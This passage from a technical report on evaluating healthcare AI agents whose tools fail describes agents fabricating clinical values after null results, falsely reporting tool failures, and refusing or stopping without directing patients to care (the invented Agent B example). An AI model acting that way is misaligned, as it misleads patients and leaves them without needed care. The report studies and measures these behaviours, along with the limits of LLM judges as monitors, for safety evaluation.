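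One group of tasks in HealthAgentBench requires agents to find errors planted in hospital records, such as impossible vital signs and conflicting demographic details. Even current frontier agents had difficulty doing a complete search. An agent that is answering a patient and has not been warned about errors will probably find fewer.

### What to measure

Zhan and colleagues' "safe success" measure covers both the answer and the record. It makes a good overall pass mark, but scoring the answer and the record separately shows what went wrong. After a referral times out, one agent may send it twice and honestly tell the patient that it couldn't confirm the referral. Another may send only one referral but tell the patient that the referral failed. The first agent needs a better check on writes, and the second needs a better message.

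| Measure | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recovery | The right advice and record, based on a valid result | Faulted runs where recovery was possible |
| Fabrication | A value or finding stated as fact without a valid tool result | All faulted runs |
| Honest failure | The agent told the user that it couldn't obtain the result | All faulted runs |
| Missed escalation | The agent advised less urgent care than the case needed, or none | Runs that needed escalation |
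| Needless escalation | The agent escalated a case that didn't need it | Runs that needed no escalation |
| False report of failure | The agent reported a failure although the tool had worked | All fault-free runs |
| Share answered | The agent answered the user's question | All runs |
| Wrong answers | The answer was wrong | Runs with an answer |

A test should count a failure as honest only if the agent reports it to the user. An agent that stops without telling the user hasn't fabricated anything, but the patient may still be waiting for the result.

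The last two measures are best considered together, as this invented example shows. Two agents each do 200 runs with faults and 200 without. Every case with a fault has a second route to the right answer, and 80 of each agent's 400 runs need escalation.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulted runs: correct recovery | 100 | 18 |
| Faulted runs: fabricated, wrong answer | 20 | 6 |
| Faulted runs: honest failure | 80 | 176 |
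| Fault-free runs: correct answer | 190 | 96 |
| Fault-free runs: wrong answer | 4 | 4 |
| Fault-free runs: false report of failure | 6 | 100 |
| Missed escalations, out of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Needless escalations, out of 320 | 16 | 3 |

Agent B was no more accurate than Agent A when it answered, and it answered only 124 of the 400 questions, compared with A's 314. Of those answers, 10 of B's (8.1%) and 24 of A's (7.6%) were wrong. B also fabricated less and escalated fewer patients needlessly, so someone who saw only the figures for wrong answers, fabrications and needless escalations would recommend B. But B replied "I can't help with that" more often, and it missed three times as many escalations as A because it then stopped without directing the patient to care.

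If the builder can adjust how readily the agents answer, the fairest way to compare two agents is to run each at several settings and plot the share of wrong answers against the share of questions answered. The better agent gives fewer wrong answers when both answer the same share of questions.

Half of the runs in this test are faulted, which is far more than a clinic would see. Suppose 2% of 10,000 real conversations include a failed result. Agent A honestly reports 40% of those 200 failures, or 80. It also falsely reports a failure in 3% of the other 9,800 conversations, or 294. Nearly four in five of its failure reports would then be false, even though 3% looks good in the test. Agent B would send 4,900 patients away even though the tool was working.

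### How many runs

Suppose an agent goes through 300 faulted runs without a silent fallback. Its true rate of silent fallbacks could still be about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Exact calculations give these upper limits, with 95% confidence:

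| Silent fallbacks seen | Independent runs | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |

The limit applies to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 300 runs are divided evenly among six kinds of failed result, each kind gets 50, and the rate for nulls alone could be as high as about 6%. If they are also divided evenly among five tools, each combination of fault and tool gets ten runs and the limit rises to 26%. It makes sense to use most of the runs on the combinations with the worst hazards.

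Repeated runs of the same case count for less than new cases, because an agent that handles a case well once will probably handle it well again. If each case has *m* runs and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the effective number of runs is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If 30 cases are run ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs. With no silent fallbacks observed, the upper limit on their rate is then about 5.5% instead of 1%. If the outcome depends entirely on the case, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 30. The reviewer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no silent fallbacks, so it has to be estimated from a more common outcome, such as honest failure. Adding new cases is usually more useful than repeating old ones, though a few repeats will show whether the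 agent behaves consistently.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fabrication rate from 10% to 5%, a builder needs about 430 independent runs of each version. HealthAgentBench shows the problem with smaller tests. Its best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 57.3% of the 75 tasks, and the next two each passed 50.7%. Each agent had one scored attempt per task, so each pass rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and the five-task gap could easily be due to chance.

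### Checking the judge

Code can score much of the test. It can look for a duplicate order, compare a potassium value with the tool results and confirm that an alert reached the clinic. A person or a second language model has to judge whether a sentence would leave a patient believing that their heart is fine, and with thousands of runs it will often be the model.

Such a judge also makes mistakes, as the early model-only check in RetryRealistic did. Before trusting a judge, the reviewer should test it on replies that at least two clinicians have labelled independently, including hard ones such as "nothing of concern came up" after a null result. The reviewer can then measure the share of fabrications that the judge catches and the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags.

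Suppose the judge catches 90% of fabrications and flags 5% of honest replies, and the agent's true fabrication rate is 2%. The judge will then flag

0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%

of replies, more than three times the true rate. In 300 runs that is about 20 flagged replies, of which 15 are honest. A clinician can read all 20 and remove the false alarms. Someone should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones will never reveal what it missed.

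Missed fabrications also raise the upper limit given by the rule of three. If a judge catches only 80% of silent fallbacks and finds none in 300 independent runs, the upper limit on their rate is about 1% divided by 0.8, or 1.25%. The judge needs rechecking whenever its model or instructions change, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the agent.

### Monitoring after release

Testing before release covers the tools only as they were at the time. Afterwards, a hospital may change a drug code or a watch manufacturer may update its software, and either change could break a tool that had passed. The simplest thing to monitor is how often each tool returns a null, an error or a partial result.

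An overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose an ECG classifier normally returns null for 15% of recordings. An update to one brand of watch, which 10% of patients use, raises that brand's rate to 35%. The overall rate rises only to 17%, which looks like ordinary variation. The monitoring software should break the rate down by device, clinic and patient group. Age is an obvious grouping for smartwatch ECGs because Campo and colleagues found more inconclusive results in people over 65.

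A falling null rate also deserves attention, because the classifier may have started guessing on noisy recordings or a programmer may have replaced nulls with a default value. The rate may also fall because the classifier has improved.

Test calls with known answers can detect such changes. Every hour, the harness could send the classifier three stored recordings: one normal, one with atrial fibrillation and one too noisy to read. The classifier should report the noisy recording as inconclusive, and any other answer is a reason to stop relying on the tool. For a record search, the builder can create a fictional patient whose highest potassium result is on the last page. Test orders should go only to a fictional patient's chart.

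The stored examples have to stay representative of current patients. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, a daily test using a patient with the old amiodarone code would have kept passing while the thyroid alert was broken for new patients. Builders should regularly add examples that come through the same route as current patients' data.

When calls to a tool stop, the tool produces no errors, so detecting this requires a separate alarm. If calls arrive independently at an average of *λ* per period, the chance of a period with none is e^(−*λ*). For a tool that usually gets 12 calls a day, a day without calls has a chance of about six in a million, so the alarm should go off the same day. For one that gets three calls a week, a week without calls has a 5% chance, so an alarm triggered by one such week would cause two or three false alarms a year. Two weeks without calls is a better trigger, with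 a chance of 0.25%. Call volume varies with weekends and holidays, so the expected number should too. To catch a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alerts, the alarm also has to compare current counts with those of a year or more ago.

The same dashboard should also show response times. Aftab notes that fail-slow faults are harder to detect than a lost connection, and a slow tool may be close to the harness's timeout.

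A clinician should read any conversation in which the log shows a failed result but no failure-response action, because it could contain a silent fallback.

### Legal duties and official advice

US and EU rules are relevant to this work, but only some are binding, and the most relevant EU rule doesn't apply yet.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to failed tools |
|---|---|---|
| US law on medical devices | Binding if the software is a device | May require review before sale |
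| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Advice | Recommends showing clinicians which data are missing |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding if the software is a device | Requires measures to reduce the risk from a single fault |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires resilience to faults |

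In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The law itself is binding, but the guidance isn't. To fall outside the definition, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

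1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

An ECG classifier fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A tool that shows clinicians known drug interactions can meet all four. If an agent combines both kinds of function, FDA assesses the device function.

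Advice to patients doesn't meet the third criterion. CITI Program, a training provider, concludes that decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device. But FDA's other policies still apply to such software, and the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for some low-risk functions.

The fourth criterion is the most relevant to failed tools. FDA recommends that the output show the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". An agent that hides a null from a doctor would go against that advice. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that detects a stroke or sepsis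 and sends an alert. It also describes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, as happened with the missing thyroid alerts.

More specific US rules for AI are still in preparation and create no duties yet. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that FDA planned to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. The final version is on FDA's lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance. In August, FDA (2026) invited comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for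 regulatory professionals.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires "high-risk" systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. It says that solutions "may include" fail-safe plans, so these are optional. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory passage of the Act, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. An agent that stops and escalates after an unconfirmed order fits that description. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test, but the records from a fault-injection test would be useful evidence of compliance.

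The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices that need an independent assessment. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The law firm Cooley points out that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI kept its original date. That duty doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that a tool failed.

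How the AI Act applies to medical devices could change again. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, confirms that the Act's requirements will apply directly to medical devices. But the Commission can now limit requirements that duplicate protections in device law, and Taylor Wessing, another law firm, describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.
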